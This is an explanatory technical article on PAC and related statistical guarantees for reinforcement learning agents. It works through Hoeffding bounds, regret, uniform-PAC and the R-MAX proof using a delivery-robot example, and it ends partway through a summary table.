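# PAC guarantees and statistical bounds on worst-case loss for reinforcement learning agents

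## Learning agents, loss and high-probability statements

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting on an environment and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's performance falls short of a named standard by at most ε after a stated amount of experience. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out the idea in 1984 for programs that classify examples, and theorists began to extend it to reinforcement learning agents in the 1990s.

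People want high-probability statements when a good average record is not enough. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a treatment policy learned from hospital records. Nobody should use it without some quantified confidence that it improves on the hospital's current practice.

### The agent's problem

In this example, a delivery robot carries parcels, one at a time, from a mail room to an office. A parcel counts as on time if it arrives within 20 steps. Two corridors lead to the office. The robot has used one of them for months. That corridor is ten steps long, people often stand in the way, and 80 per cent of parcels arrive on time. The other corridor is only six steps long, but the robot has never entered it, and nobody knows the share q of parcels that would arrive on time that way.

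The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its ingredients, as Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, list them, are these:

- a set of states (here, the robot's position);
- a set of actions (enter this corridor or that one, go forward, go back);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
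- a reward function (here 1 when a parcel arrives on time, otherwise 0);
- a rule for where the agent starts;
- either a horizon or a discount factor, which settles how far ahead rewards count.

The interaction is a loop. The agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward, observes the next state, and goes round again.

The model requires the next state and the reward to depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a door in the new corridor locks after every third passage. The robot's position alone then no longer predicts what happens next, so the modeller has to add a count of passages to the state.

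A policy is a rule that picks each action, either from the current state alone or from the whole history. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average from a given state, and V(π) is the value of policy π from the mail room. "Always take the known corridor" has value 0.8, and "always take the unknown corridor" has value q.

The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode, here 20. The best action can depend on the time left. For example, with eight steps to go, only the short corridor can still get the parcel delivered on time. Where a task has no natural end, theorists usually replace the horizon with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t. In the navigation example of Agarwal and colleagues, an agent that earns 1 on reaching its goal after d steps has value γ^d. With γ = 0.95 and nobody in the way, the ten-step corridor would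 be worth about 0.60 and the six-step corridor about 0.74, so discounting favors the faster route. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95, so the discount factor works as a soft horizon.

A policy's loss is how far its value falls short of a comparator's, usually the best policy's. If V* is the best achievable value, the loss of π is V* − V(π). If q is 0.9, the best policy is to take the unknown corridor, and a robot that keeps to its old route has a loss of 0.1 per delivery. If q is 0.5, the old route has no loss and the corridor has a loss of 0.3.

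*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures loss as the shortfall against the best policy in a chosen class. That policy may be much worse than the best policy overall, so a small loss does not necessarily mean that the agent performs well.

A robot with zero loss can still have mishaps. With q = 0.9, even the best policy delivers one parcel in ten late. The robot also cannot calculate its loss from its own record, because V* depends on q, which the robot does not know.

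### Valiant's definition

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) studies a simpler learner, which only has to recognise whether a yes-or-no concept applies to a piece of data. The learner receives positive examples of the concept, drawn from a probability distribution about which it may assume nothing. A class of concepts is learnable if a single algorithm can learn every concept in the class under every distribution. For a given parameter h, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produce a recognition program that never accepts a wrong case and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the right ones. The number of steps it takes may grow only polynomially with h and the size of the problem.

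For brevity, Valiant used a single parameter, h, to set both the error tolerance and the failure probability, but he remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later writers used ε for the tolerance, which is how wrong the answer may be ("approximately correct"), and δ for the failure probability, which is how often the procedure may fail to deliver an answer that good ("probably"). The name PAC also came later. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, credit it to work by Angluin in 1988.

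An example in Valiant's paper illustrates the difference between ε and δ. An urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and someone draws a random sample to learn which types there are. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, which is about 2,920 for ten types and h = 100. With probability above 99 per cent, the types in the sample then account for all but at most 1 per cent of the marbles in the urn. Here ε is the 1 per cent of marbles whose types may be missing from the sample, and δ, also 1 per cent, bounds the probability of drawing a sample whose missing types make up more of the urn than that.

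If the missing types still make up at least 1 per cent of the urn at the end, then every draw had at least a 1 per cent chance of turning up a new type, yet fewer than ten of the 2,920 draws did. That is improbable whatever the proportions of the types, so the learner does not need to know them.

### Where the probability comes from

For example, we can estimate a coin's unknown probability of heads, p, by the share of heads in n tosses. If the coin is fair, the estimate is off by 0.1 or more about 75 per cent of the time with ten tosses, about 6 per cent of the time with 100 tosses, and less than once in a billion times with 1,000 tosses.

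Those figures come from counting outcomes for a coin whose p is 0.5. A learner that does not know p needs a limit that holds for every p, and Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 provides one. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, let S be the sum of n independent random quantities, the i-th of which always lies between a_i and b_i. Then for any t > 0,

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²).

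Each toss contributes 0 or 1, so the sum in the denominator is n. Setting t = nε and counting errors in both directions gives

P(the estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The exponential comes from applying Markov's inequality to exp(s(S − E[S])), where s is any positive number. By this inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so it is enough to bound the mean of exp(s(S − E[S])). Because the tosses are independent, this mean is a product of n means, one per toss, and each is at most exp(s²/8) when the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The probability that S exceeds its mean by nε is therefore at most exp(−snε + ns²/8). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

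Now set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this is 5.298/0.005, or about 1,060 independent trials. Higher precision (smaller ε) requires many more additional trials than higher confidence (smaller δ). Halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the requirement to about 4,240. Cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, with ε at 0.05 raises it from about 1,060 to about 1,980.

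The inequality is loose because it covers every p. For 100 tosses and an error of 0.1, it gives an upper limit of 27 per cent, while the true probability for a fair coin is 6 per cent. For ten tosses it gives 1.64. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is true but carries no information, since no probability can exceed 1.

The coin example also applies to the robot. If the robot knows the 0.8 exactly, it can make 1,060 trips through the unknown corridor to estimate q, then always use whichever corridor looks better. When the estimate is within 0.05 of q, the robot can choose the worse corridor only if q is within 0.05 of 0.8, so its loss is at most 0.05. The estimate is that accurate with probability at least 0.99, so this procedure has a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The guarantee assumes that the trips are independent and that q is the same each time.

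### What δ refers to

The definition in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the meaning of δ explicit. An algorithm is PAC for a class of MDPs if, for every MDP in the class, the policy π that it finally outputs satisfies

P(V(π) ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over all the randomness of the algorithm and the environment. The order is important. The environment comes first and stays fixed, and only then does chance enter, through the data.

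If a thousand copies of the robot each ran the 1,060-trip procedure in identical buildings, their records would differ by chance, and on average at most ten of them would end up with a policy whose loss exceeds 0.05. Once a particular robot has its policy, whether the loss is within that tolerance is a fixed fact.

δ is therefore not the chance of an accident. A policy's failure rate is part of its value, and δ does not bound it. If q = 0.9, a robot that has correctly settled on the new corridor still delivers one parcel in ten late, even though δ is one in a hundred.

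The value 1 − δ is also not the degree of belief that someone should have in one particular policy. Suppose a company owns a thousand buildings, and in 999 of them the unknown corridor is worse than the known one. The company switches its robot to the unknown corridor wherever that corridor's measured success rate reaches 0.85. Hoeffding's inequality limits overestimates of 0.05 or more to 0.5 per cent of cases, which permits about five mistaken switches against one correct switch. Given that a robot has switched, the chance that it was right to do so could be as low as one in six, even though every step complied with δ = 0.01. The true number of mistakes would probably be far smaller, because the inequality is loose here, but the guarantee does not establish that. A degree of belief also requires a prior, which is an assumption about how common good corridors are. PAC statements use no prior,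 so they hold in every environment of the class, but they do not give the owner of one robot the probability that its switch was right.

The guarantee also sets no limit on how bad the policy is when the unlucky draw occurs. This hardly matters if rewards are between 0 and 1 per delivery, because the loss averaged over all draws is still at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If one failure could do a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary delivery does good, the same δ of 0.01 is alarming. In addition, δ covers only bad luck within the model. If the robot made its trips in August and the corridor fills with students in October, the guarantee is still correct for the August conditions but does not cover the October ones.

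### When the learner's choices produce the data

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* presents its PAC objective as a direct extension of the one for supervised learning, in which the learner receives examples with the answers attached. The two guarantees have the same form, but the source of the data makes reinforcement learning more difficult. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) sets out what changes.

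The agent collects its own data, so what it learns depends on what it does. A million trips through the known corridor can give a precise estimate of the 0.8 but no information about q. In Valiant's setting, the learner is also trained and tested on examples from the same distribution. An agent that improves its policy starts to visit different states, which changes the distribution it is tested on.

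The data are also no longer independent. Successive positions within one delivery depend on each other, but the dependence created by the agent's decisions is harder to handle. Suppose a robot tries the unknown corridor and abandons it for good as soon as its success rate there drops below 0.8. Suppose also that the true rate is 0.9, which makes the new corridor the better one. A single late parcel in the first four trips pulls the observed rate below 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. At least a third of such robots therefore give up the better corridor almost at once and never collect the data that would correct their estimate. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, because it assumes a number of trials fixed in advance, and here that number depends on the results. Proofs for acting agents need tools that allow for this dependence, such as Azuma's inequality,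 which replaces independence with the weaker condition that each new error averages zero given everything that came before.

The agent also gets less feedback. Its goal is a large total reward, but at each step it observes only the immediate reward. A robot that turns into the wrong corridor receives a reward of 0 at that step, just as it would in the right one, and must work out later which choice lowered its total reward.

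A guarantee on the final policy does not limit the losses an agent incurs while learning. Valiant's learner makes its mistakes before anyone relies on it, and Strehl and colleagues accordingly describe his notion as more "off-line" than theirs. Kakade points out that an agent with no simulator has no sharp boundary between training and use, and must cope with its own "youthful mistakes". In the robot example, if q is 0.5, the 1,060 test trips produce about 318 more late parcels than the old route would have. Steier also uses the example of a clinical trial that cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment while an algorithm converges. A guarantee on the final policy would not protect the patients treated before then. Other criteria, including regret and the PAC-MDP criterion, count performance during learning.

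How much harm this does depends on the agent's access to its environment. Kakade distinguishes three degrees of access. With a generative model, which is a simulator that can start from any state, the 1,060 trips use only computing time. With resets, the agent acts in the environment itself but can return to a starting state. With neither, its experience is one continuous sequence. The robot's procedure needs resets, because after every trip, on time or late, the robot must be back in the mail room and in working order for the next independent trial. If the unknown corridor has an open stairwell halfway along, the robot may fall on its first bad trip and be unable to make another. Theorists call the state at the bottom of the stairs a trap.

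## What each kind of guarantee promises

Suppose someone carries the delivery robot back to the mail room after every trip, so that each delivery is a separate episode. In episode k the robot follows a policy π_k with loss Δ_k = V* − V(π_k). The robot can change its policy after every delivery, so it produces a sequence of losses Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that the usual performance measures are all functions of this sequence. A guarantee may limit the loss of the final policy, the number of losses above ε, or the sum of the losses, and a limit on one of these can leave the others almost unrestricted.

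N_ε is the number of episodes with loss above ε in an infinite run. The regret after K episodes is R(K) = Δ₁ + … + Δ_K.

### A good final policy

The guarantee for the robot's 1,060-trip procedure is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy the algorithm outputs after its learning episodes has a loss of at most ε. The guarantee does not limit losses during those episodes.

Confusingly, many papers use the same label, (ε, δ)-PAC, for a limit on the number of bad episodes. Dann and colleagues define it as

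P(N_ε > F(1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial that also depends on H and on the numbers of states and actions, S and A. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn against conflating this with the task of identifying a near-optimal action. (A multi-armed bandit is a one-step problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, like the robot's choice of corridor.)

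Each of the two guarantees can be converted into the other. If an agent learns for N episodes and then always uses the policy it has learned, it has at most N bad episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. Conversely, suppose that at most F episodes are bad, with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit does not reveal which episodes are bad, but the designer can run 100F episodes and pick the policy used in one of them at random. When the limit holds, that policy is bad with probability at most 0.01, so the total failure probability is at most δ + 0.01.

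### A limit on the number of bad steps

Kakade wanted a criterion for agents that live through one unbroken run, with no episodes and no final policy. At step t such an agent is in state s_t, and A_t stands for everything the algorithm would do from then on, further learning included. Step t is bad if

V^{A_t}(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

An algorithm's sample complexity of exploration is the number of bad steps it takes in the whole run. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The polynomial does not include the length of the run, so a longer run does not raise the bound.

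A step is bad because of the agent's plan, regardless of the outcome. If the robot takes the best route and a crowd delays it, the step is not bad. If the robot sets off on a test trip with an expected loss of more than ε, the step is bad even when the parcel arrives on time. The comparison starts from s_t, the agent's current state, so it leaves out any value the agent lost on the way there. Kakade notes that the agent needs to know how to act well only in the states it visits.

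Strehl and colleagues note that a PAC-MDP bound limits how many bad steps occur, but not when they occur or how bad each one is. With a limit of 1,000 bad steps, an agent could take 400 in its first week and the rest over the next ten years, including one on the day when the most is at stake. At any of these steps, the agent's policy could fall short of the optimal value by slightly more than ε or by the entire value.

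A PAC guarantee does not count losses below ε, so an algorithm can meet the guarantee without improving further once its loss is below ε. Suppose the unknown corridor's success rate q is 0.81, slightly better than the old route's 0.8. After 1,060 test trips, about one robot in five measures a rate below 0.8 and goes back to the old route for good. It then loses 0.01 per delivery, which is well within the tolerance of 0.05, so N_0.05 is zero. After 100,000 further deliveries, it has delivered about 1,000 more parcels late than it would have by using the corridor. Dann and colleagues note that an (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm may lose more than ε/2 in every episode. They add that many published algorithms do behave this way, because they stop learning once they find an ε-optimal policy.

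### A limit on the total loss

A high-probability regret bound adds up losses of every size:

P(R(K) > F(K, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ.

This version holds for one K at a time, while a uniform version holds for all K at once with the same total failure probability δ. In episodic MDPs the best achievable regret grows like √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. The robot stuck on the old route would eventually violate such a bound, because its regret grows in proportion to K.

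However, √K grows without limit. Suppose an agent follows the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all others. If no episode can lose more than 1, its regret is at most √K, which is an excellent rate. Yet it follows the worst policy in 1,000 of the first million episodes and keeps returning to it indefinitely. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where the regret bound can be the same for a few severe complications as for many minor side effects. An algorithm can meet even an optimal regret bound while giving infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

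Some standard algorithms never stop retrying bad actions, although the retries become rarer. UCRL2 and UCBVI, two algorithms with good regret bounds, score each action by its estimated value plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance is proportional to √(log k / n), where k is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. While the agent neglects an action, n stays fixed and log k grows. Eventually the allowance raises the neglected action's score above the best action's, and the agent tries it again.

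Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret, which averages over all runs, that grows more slowly than K. This holds even if the only environments are bandits with two actions. Suppose that in a building with q = 0.5 the robot gets disappointing results from the unknown corridor and gives it up for good after finitely many trips. The same results are unlikely but possible in a building with q = 0.9, and the robot would give up there too, since it sees only the results. It would then lose 0.1 per delivery forever. If this has any positive probability, the expected regret grows in proportion to K.

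Sukenik and Merlis found that this proof assumes deterministic policies. Its conclusion need not hold for a robot that picks its corridor partly at random. If q is 0.5 and the robot enters the bad corridor with a probability of 1 per cent in each episode, its policy has an average loss of 0.003. The PAC count uses this average, so no episode counts as bad at ε = 0.05, even one in which the robot enters the bad corridor. The robot still never stops collecting data. Sukenik and Merlis show that, in bandits, randomised algorithms can combine slowly growing expected regret with a finite PAC bound for every ε.

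### A limit at every tolerance at once

Dann and colleagues proposed uniform-PAC to repair the defects of both PAC and regret bounds. An algorithm is uniform-PAC for a given δ if

P(there is an ε > 0 with N_ε > F(1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ.

Suppose that F is 100/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot has at most 10,000 episodes with a loss above 0.1, at most a million with a loss above 0.01, at most 100 million with a loss above 0.001, and so on. All these limits hold together. The algorithm has no target ε, so it never reaches a point where it may stop learning.

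The main theorem applies to algorithms for which F is of order C₁/ε + C₂/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, such an algorithm's losses converge to zero, and its regret is of order √(C₂K) + max{C₁, C₂} for every K, again up to logarithmic factors. The definition also directly implies that the algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC for every ε.

The regret bound comes from adding up the losses by size instead of by date. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no loss exceeds H, and a loss Δ_k is the length of the stretch of ε between 0 and H on which Δ_k > ε. Summing over K episodes, the regret is the area under the curve that shows, for each ε, how many of those episodes lost more than ε. That number is at most K, and at most F, so

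R(K) ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min{K, F(1/ε, log(1/δ))} dε.

Take F = C/ε², without the smaller terms. The two limits cross at ε₀ = √(C/K):

- For ε below ε₀, K is the smaller limit, and the area is Kε₀ = √(CK).
- For ε above ε₀, C/ε² is the smaller limit, and the area is C/ε₀ − C/H, which is less than √(CK).

The regret is therefore less than 2√(CK). For C = 100 and K = 1,000,000 episodes, the regret is less than 20,000, which is an average loss of less than 0.02 per episode.

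An ordinary PAC bound limits the number of episodes that lose more than ε, for a single value of ε. Up to C/ε² episodes may lose as much as H each, and the rest may each lose ε, so the best available bound on regret over K episodes is about CH/ε² + Kε. Someone who knows K in advance can choose ε to minimize this bound, but it still grows like K^(2/3). For a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, while √K is 1,000. Dann and colleagues prove that an ordinary PAC bound cannot be converted into a better regret bound.

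They knew of no existing uniform-PAC algorithm, so they built one, UBEV, for MDPs small enough to list every state in a table. In larger problems the agent has to estimate values from features of the state, and *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extended the guarantee to estimates that are weighted sums of features. This assumes realizability, meaning that some such sum gives the right values. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), which covers environments with deterministic transitions, includes a bound for models that are slightly wrong. That bound limits only the number of episodes whose loss exceeds ε plus a fixed floor, which grows with the model's error and with the square of the horizon. Losses below the floor can continue indefinitely, so the bound no longer guarantees convergence.

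### Late failures and failures with probability δ

With F = 100/ε², a uniform-PAC robot may still have 400 episodes with a loss above 0.5, and all of them may come in its tenth year. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that this is unacceptable in a clinical trial, where later patients should benefit from what doctors learned on earlier ones. Their uniform last-iterate guarantee limits each loss by its date:

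P(Δ_k ≤ F(δ, k) for every k) ≥ 1 − δ.

The limit on Δ_k, the loss in episode k, can shrink like 1/√k, apart from logarithmic factors, but no faster. This guarantee implies uniform-PAC, because if Δ_k is at most c/√k, a loss above ε can occur only before episode c²/ε². Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data indicate that it is worse can achieve the 1/√k rate, but Liu and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms, which choose the actions that might still turn out best, cannot.

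This guarantee is weakest at the start, when the agent has the least data. If c is 10 and the loss per episode is at most 1, then c/√k is at least 1 for the first 100 episodes, so the robot can do anything in those episodes without violating the guarantee.

All the guarantees so far share a second gap. An algorithm can satisfy any of them and still act badly forever in a fraction δ of runs. Sukenik and Merlis therefore bound the expected value of N_ε over all runs. If this average is finite for every ε, the loss converges to zero with probability 1. By Markov's inequality, an average of m also means that N_ε is at most m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit is weak when δ is small, because it grows with 1/δ, whereas the usual PAC bounds grow only with log(1/δ). The results so far cover only bandits, and no deterministic algorithm can keep the average finite in every bandit.

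### Three meanings of "worst case"

Theorists often describe PAC and regret bounds as worst-case bounds, meaning that they cover the worst environment in a class. The polynomial F has to hold for every MDP with S states, A actions and horizon H, including those designed to be hard to learn. All four guarantees (a good final policy, PAC-MDP, high-probability regret and uniform-PAC) cover the worst case in this sense. This makes the bounds pessimistic, and Strehl and colleagues concede that they can be too conservative for the MDPs people encounter in practice.

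A robot's owner may care more about the worst model that is plausible given the data. Suppose 870 of the robot's 1,060 test parcels arrived on time, a rate of 0.82. At δ = 0.01, the confidence set from Hoeffding's inequality contains every q between about 0.77 and 0.87. In the worst of these buildings, the new corridor has a value of 0.77, so switching to it loses at most 0.03 per delivery if the true q is in the set. None of the four guarantees gives such a figure. A designer can write down F before the robot has moved, so F cannot reflect the data the robot collects. Per-episode certificates, which Steier describes as data-dependent bounds on the current policy's loss, come closer.

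Many of the algorithms and proofs use confidence sets. UBEV maintains a confidence set of models and, in each episode, acts as if the most favourable one were true. This is a good way to explore, because the agent either does well or collects data showing that the model was too optimistic. An agent designed to avoid harm would instead plan for the least favourable model in the set.

"Worst case" can also mean the worst outcome of a single policy, such as a late parcel. None of the four guarantees covers this, because every loss in this section is a difference between two averages over outcomes. A designer who cares about bad outcomes needs a different measure, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent.

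### A disaster within the tolerance

Suppose now that the old corridor is clear of people and every parcel sent that way arrives on time. Parcels sent by the short corridor also arrive on time, except on one trip in 1,000, when the robot falls down the open stairwell and destroys the parcel. Someone repairs the robot before the next delivery. The old corridor has value 1 and the short corridor has value 0.999, so the loss from using the short corridor is 0.1 per cent of the value.

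Taking the short corridor is ε-optimal for ε = 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, so a PAC algorithm may output it as the final policy at any of these settings. A guarantee that limits the number of bad episodes doesn't count any delivery through the short corridor as bad, even one that ends in a fall down the stairs. Over 3,000 deliveries, the chance of at least one fall is 95 per cent.

Uniform-PAC excludes this policy in the long run, since it requires the losses to converge to zero. But with F = 100/ε², the robot could first use the short corridor for about 100 million deliveries and fall about 100,000 times. Setting ε below 0.001 in an ordinary PAC bound also takes many test trips. Their number grows with 1/ε², so lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies it by 2,500.

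No choice of tolerance can distinguish between the two routes if they have equal value. If one parcel in 1,000 arrives late by the old route, both policies are worth 0.999 and are optimal, because the reward function assigns the same reward to a late parcel and a wrecked robot.

The designer can change that by giving a fall a reward of −1,000. The loss from using the short corridor then rises from 0.001 to 1.001, which exceeds any reasonable tolerance. But the range of rewards also grows from 1 to 1,001, and the number of trials that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of that range. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the number rises from 1,060 to about a billion. Inequalities that take the variance into account require far fewer trials, but 1,060 would still be too few, because the robot has a 35 per cent chance of completing them all without a fall. The designer also has to know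 about the stairwell to set this penalty.

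## How a PAC bound is derived

The proof for the robot's 1,060-trip procedure is short because the robot has only one number, q, to learn. In a larger MDP, the agent must learn where each action leads and what it earns in every state, and it can test an action in a state only after reaching that state. In the standard proof, the agent assumes that any action it has rarely tried in a state is excellent. It then either performs well or tries an unfamiliar action, and in a finite MDP it eventually has no unfamiliar actions left.

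Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced R-MAX, a very simple algorithm of this kind. Strehl and colleagues analysed a version of it for an agent that acts in one unbroken run with discounted rewards.

Suppose the robot's building has ten positions and the robot can make four moves from each, so S = 10, A = 4, and there are 40 state-action pairs. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, no policy has a value above 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

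### Confidence intervals for one pair

For each pair (s, a), the agent records how many times it has taken action a in state s, the rewards it received, and the states that followed. It estimates the true mean reward as the average of those rewards, and the probability of moving to s′ as the fraction of visits to (s, a) that led to s′.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval for the reward. After m visits, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

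error in the mean reward ≤ √(ln(2/δ′) / (2m)).

The transition estimate consists of ten probabilities, so the proof measures its error by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the ten absolute differences. If a move succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and the robot estimates 0.88 and 0.12, the L1 distance is 0.04. With probability at least 1 − δ′,

L1 distance ≤ √(2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ′) / m).

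This formula also follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. Ten states have 1,024 subsets, or 1,022 without the empty set and the full set, whose probabilities are always 0 and 1. Landing in a given subset is like a coin toss, so the probability of overestimating its chance by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Setting t to half the L1 distance and adding up the 1,022 bounds gives the formula. Because ln(2^S) is proportional to S, the number of visits needed per pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

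### The union bound

Adding up those probabilities applies the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

The proof uses the union bound again because the intervals for all 40 pairs must hold at the same time. If each interval had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure among 40 independent intervals would be 33 per cent. Even one failure can do harm, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

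The remedy is to divide the failure probability δ equally among the pairs. With δ = 0.01, each of the 40 pairs gets 0.00025. To estimate one quantity per pair to within 0.05, the robot then needs ln(2/0.00025)/0.005, or about 1,798 visits per pair, compared with 1,060 for a single pair. The requirement rises by only 70 per cent because it grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Strehl and colleagues need two intervals per state-action pair, one for the reward and one for the transition probabilities, so they divide δ by 2SA. In the example, this gives each of the 80 intervals a failure probability of 0.000125. Bounding the error in a pair's mean reward by 0.05 then takes about 1,940 visits to that pair, and bounding the L1 error in its transition probabilities by 0.05 takes about 12,700.

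### From model error to value error

An accurate model is useful only if policies have nearly the same value in the model as in the real environment. The result that establishes this is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Take two MDPs with the same states and actions. Suppose that, for every pair, their mean rewards differ by at most α and their transition probabilities by at most 2β in L1 distance. The value of any fixed policy then differs between them by at most

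α/(1 − γ) + γβ/(1 − γ)².

To prove this, let D be the largest difference in the policy's value over all starting states, and follow the policy for one step in both MDPs:

- The immediate rewards differ by at most α.
- An L1 distance of 2β means that probability β has moved from some next states to others. No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the discounted future value by at most γβ/(1 − γ).
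- From the next state on, the difference is again at most D, which discounting reduces to γD.

Therefore D ≤ α + γβ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. Strehl and Littman (2005) prove a slightly tighter version in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*.

The robot's 12,700 visits per pair now seem too few. A reward error of 0.05 adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the value error. An L1 distance of 0.05 means β = 0.025, which adds 0.95 × 0.025 × 400 = 9.5. The total is 10.5 on a scale from 0 to 20. Transition errors add more because a robot that ends up in the wrong place can lose value on every later step.

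To get the value error down to 1, which is 5 per cent of the scale, the robot must reduce the L1 distance to 0.005. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many visits, or about 1.27 million per pair. The transition term is then 0.95 and the reward term about 0.04.

A longer horizon raises the requirement further, because for a fixed error the number of visits grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the soft horizon grows from 20 steps to 100, and keeping the value error within 1 takes roughly 800 million visits per pair. If the allowed error grows in proportion to the value scale, to 5 out of 100, the robot still needs about 32 million visits per pair.

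### R-MAX and its "known" threshold

R-MAX classes a pair as known once the agent has visited it m times. It works as follows:

1. Give every pair the maximum value, here 20.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest value, and record the reward and the next state.
3. When a pair reaches m visits, put its estimates into the model, recompute the values of all known pairs, and continue.

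In the robot's model, an unknown action leads to a state that gives the maximum reward forever. The algorithm uses only the first m visits to each state-action pair, so the robot changes its model at most 40 times.

The proof compares three environments. M is the real one. M_K is identical to M for known pairs but gives every unknown pair the value 20. M̂ is the agent's model, which has the same structure as M_K but contains estimates for the known pairs. No policy can earn more than 20 in M, so replacing the unknown parts of M by the maximum value cannot lower the best achievable value. By the simulation lemma, any policy's value in M̂ is within ε₁ of its value in M_K, where ε₁ is 1 if m is 1.27 million. The highest value in the agent's model, V̂(s), therefore satisfies

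V̂(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε₁.

Theorists call this property optimism. The model may greatly overestimate what the agent can achieve, but it cannot underestimate it by more than ε₁.

### Performing well or learning something

Let W be the event that the robot takes an unknown action within the next T steps. Until that happens, M and M_K behave identically. The value of the robot's actual behaviour over those T steps therefore falls short of its value in M_K by at most 20 × P(W). For γ = 0.95, rewards more than 60 steps away are worth less than 1 in total, so T = 60 is enough. If A is the algorithm and π its current policy, then

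V^A(s) ≥ V^π(s in M_K) − 1 − 20 P(W)
≥ V̂(s) − 2 − 20 P(W)
≥ V*(s) − 3 − 20 P(W).

The first line subtracts the rewards beyond 60 steps, the second the model error, and the third the possible shortfall in optimism.

If P(W) is below 0.05, the robot's loss is less than 4. If P(W) is at least 0.05, its loss may be larger, but the robot has at least a 5 per cent chance of taking an unknown action within 60 steps. The robot does not need to work out which case applies, because it follows the same policy in both.

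Each of the 40 pairs stays unknown for 1.27 million visits, so the agent can take at most about 51 million unknown actions. At any step with P(W) ≥ 0.05, the agent has at least a 5 per cent chance of taking an unknown action in the following 60 steps, and each unknown action falls in the 60-step window of at most 60 such steps. On average there can therefore be at most 51 million × 60/0.05, or about 61 billion, steps with a loss above 4. At one step per second, that is more than 1,900 years. To turn this average into a high-probability limit, the proof uses a bound for coin tosses that may fail with a further probability δ, so the total failure probability is 2δ.

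The same multiplication explains the exponents in the general bound. The threshold m grows like S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), there are SA pairs, and each unknown visit can account for about 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) bad steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the product is

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

which is the limit that Strehl and colleagues give for R-MAX. Reducing the robot's tolerance from 4 to 1 means dividing each of the four error terms by four, which alone raises m to about 20 million.

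Prior knowledge can lower these figures. Strehl and colleagues let the designer replace the initial value of 20 with any U(s, a) that is at least the pair's true best value. The agent almost never tries a pair whose U(s, a) is more than ε below the value of the best action in that state. If 15 of the robot's 40 pairs are moves into walls and the designer gives them values that low, the limit on unknown visits falls from 51 million to 32 million. But if the designer sets U(s, a) too low for the best action, the robot may never try that action.

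Each step of the proof relies on different assumptions about the environment:

| Step | Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | Markov property; probabilities that stay the same over time; rewards in a known range | Visits to the same pair sample different distributions, so past averages may not predict future outcomes |
| Union bound over pairs | Finitely many pairs | Equal shares of δ shrink to zero |
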